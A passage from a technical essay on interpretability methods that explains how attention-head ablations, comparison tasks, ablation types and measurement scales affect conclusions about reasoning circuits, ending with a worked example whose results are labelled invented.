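A closer comparison varies only the number of reasoning steps. *Think Parallax* (2025) did this with a system that retrieves linked facts from a database and has attention heads separate from the language model's. Removing the heads associated with long chains had a negligible effect on one-step questions but lowered performance by 0.262 on questions with three or more steps.

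General damage accumulates over steps, so a larger drop on long chains is not enough to show that one particular step is damaged. If each step fails independently with probability γ, a chain of *N* steps succeeds with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$, an approximation that Shan and colleagues use for counting. A fault that causes 10% of all steps to fail would lower accuracy by 10 points on one-step questions and by 27 points on three-step ones. If the damage were general, the drop of 0.262 would imply a loss of roughly 0.1 on one-step questions. The actual loss was negligible, so the damage looks specific to longer chains.

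The comparison task also needs joint removals. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested its deductive-reasoning heads on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. Removing the heads for one role at a time did about as much damage as removing random heads, but removing all three roles together did much more. An experimenter who tested only single roles might have concluded that the heads were specific to deduction. (The random set contained 3% of the model's heads and a single role only about 1%, so even the single roles may have been unusually important for their size.)

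Heads can pass a matched control but fail a comparison with another task. Huang found this with five heads selected for copying words in GPT-2 small. On examples not used for the selection, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. Huang then subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic. The selected heads' remaining advantage was 0.139 nats, which random heads matched or exceeded in about 8% of draws. In a larger rerun, the advantage fell to 0.056 nats, and random heads did as well in 27% of draws. The heads matter, but this is weak evidence that they matter for copying in particular. Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task here because the model gets none of it right.

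### The replacement can change the interaction

Heads rank differently under different ablation methods. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson compared several methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a nearly identical prompt with different names. This removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. Across heads and MLPs, the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage.

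Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation also removes a head's constant output, so it can make more of a model look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance. The choice matters less for some heads. Ablating the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found did similar damage with either method.

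Measured interactions can even change sign. Suppose two heads each output 2 when a message is present and 0 when it is absent, and the message is present in half of the prompts. A later unit reports the message if the sum exceeds 2.5. These are the shares of prompts on which it is right, with an interaction equal to the sum of the single drops minus the joint drop:

| Ablation | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | Interaction |
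|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 50% | 50% | +50 points |
| Resample | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Mean | 100% | 100% | 50% | −50 points |
| Optimal | 100% | 100% | 50% | −50 points |

Each head carries the whole message, so the heads' information is redundant, as mean and optimal ablation show. Zero ablation makes the heads look synergistic because it sets one head's output to an unusually low value, and the other head can't push the sum past the threshold alone. Experimenters should therefore measure an important interaction again with a second kind of ablation.

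Another option is to subtract the effect of a matched disturbance. In versions of the counting task where the model answers immediately, Shan and colleagues removed the directions that carry count information at two stages: retrieving the records and forming the answer. Each control removed a direction of matched size that did not carry the count. Removing the retrieval information raised the error by 12.6 percentage points more than its control did in Qwen and 9.8 points more in Gemma. For the answer information, the differences were 53.9 and 52.0 points. Removing the retrieval information did less additional damage when the answer information was already gone, which is the AND pattern expected if the second stage uses the output of the first.

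### The scale can change it too

Effects that add on one scale need not add on another. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and removing either of two heads multiplies the right token's probability by 0.7, whether or not the other head is on:

| Measure | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.105 | −0.462 | −0.819 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | +0.081 |
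| Logit margin | 2.20 | 0.53 | −0.24 | +0.90 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The same two heads can look independent, synergistic or redundant depending on the measure. I think the logit margin is the best default for heads, because their outputs add in the residual stream and the logits are a linear function of that stream, apart from a final normalisation. An interaction is more convincing if it has the same sign when measured in log-probability. Accuracy on a single problem jumps from 1 to 0 when the answer becomes wrong. Averaging over many problems smooths this jump, but the result still depends on how close each problem was to the threshold.

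Scale also affects comparison tasks. Suppose a general-purpose head adds 1 to the margin on every prompt. Removing it lowers the right token's log-probability by 0.30 nats where the model gave that token a probability of 0.80, but by only 0.08 nats where the probability was 0.95. If the reasoning task is the harder one, the head will wrongly look specific to reasoning. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing comparison prompts on which the intact model is equally confident.

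### A worked test

The following test combines parts of these published experiments. It is an illustration, and all the results are invented.

The test problem is "Ben fills 3 bags with 4 shells each, then gives away 5 shells. How many are left?" The model has to multiply before it subtracts. Every run receives the same question and the same opening of a solution, "Ben starts with", and the value function is the log probability of "12" as the next token. Because the text is the same in every run, earlier mistakes and later corrections can't affect the score.

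In the one-step control, Ben has 12 shells and gives away 5. The opening and next token are the same, but the model only has to copy the 12. The experimenter prepares 120 such pairs with different numbers, chosen so that the intact model gives the right token a probability of about 0.80 in both versions. All removals use mean ablation.

Suppose that removing a head P lowers the log-probability by 0.30 on the two-step problems and 0.02 on the controls. The experimenter then removes four other heads, alone and together with P. Random heads from the same layers give single drops of up to 0.05. These are the drops in log-probability:

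| Head | Two-step, alone | Two-step, with P | Interaction | Control, alone | Control, with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| K | 0.01 | 1.60 | −1.29 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| G | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.31 | +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Head D drives this step specifically, because removing it cuts the probability of "12" from 0.80 to 0.24 when the model has to multiply but has little effect when the model can copy the answer. D might do the multiplication, or it might only move the 3 and the 4 to where they are needed. Replacing D's output with its output from a problem with 3 bags of 5 shells would show whether the probability of "15" rises.

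Head K is a backup for head P. K looks irrelevant when removed alone, but when P has already been removed, removing K cuts the probability from 0.59 to 0.16. To check that K backs up P in particular, the experimenter can repeat the test with random heads from P's layer in place of P, and the interaction should disappear.

G is a general-purpose head, because it contributes nearly as much to copying as to multiplying. It has the largest single effect on the two-step problems, so a search without the control would rank it first. It still meets the broad definition of a driver, since the model can't write "12" without it.

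B looks like a bystander, though only for the combinations in the table.

A search over 100 heads needs 5,051 settings: one with every head intact, 100 with a single head removed and 4,950 with a pair removed. Running the controls in each setting as well doubles this to 10,102 runs. At the speed Butler and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.7 seconds for 120 questions, this would take just under five hours. Testing every triple too would add 323,400 runs and more than six days.

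With 4,950 pairs, about 250 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The experimenter should therefore retest the largest interactions on new problems, as Huang did for single heads.
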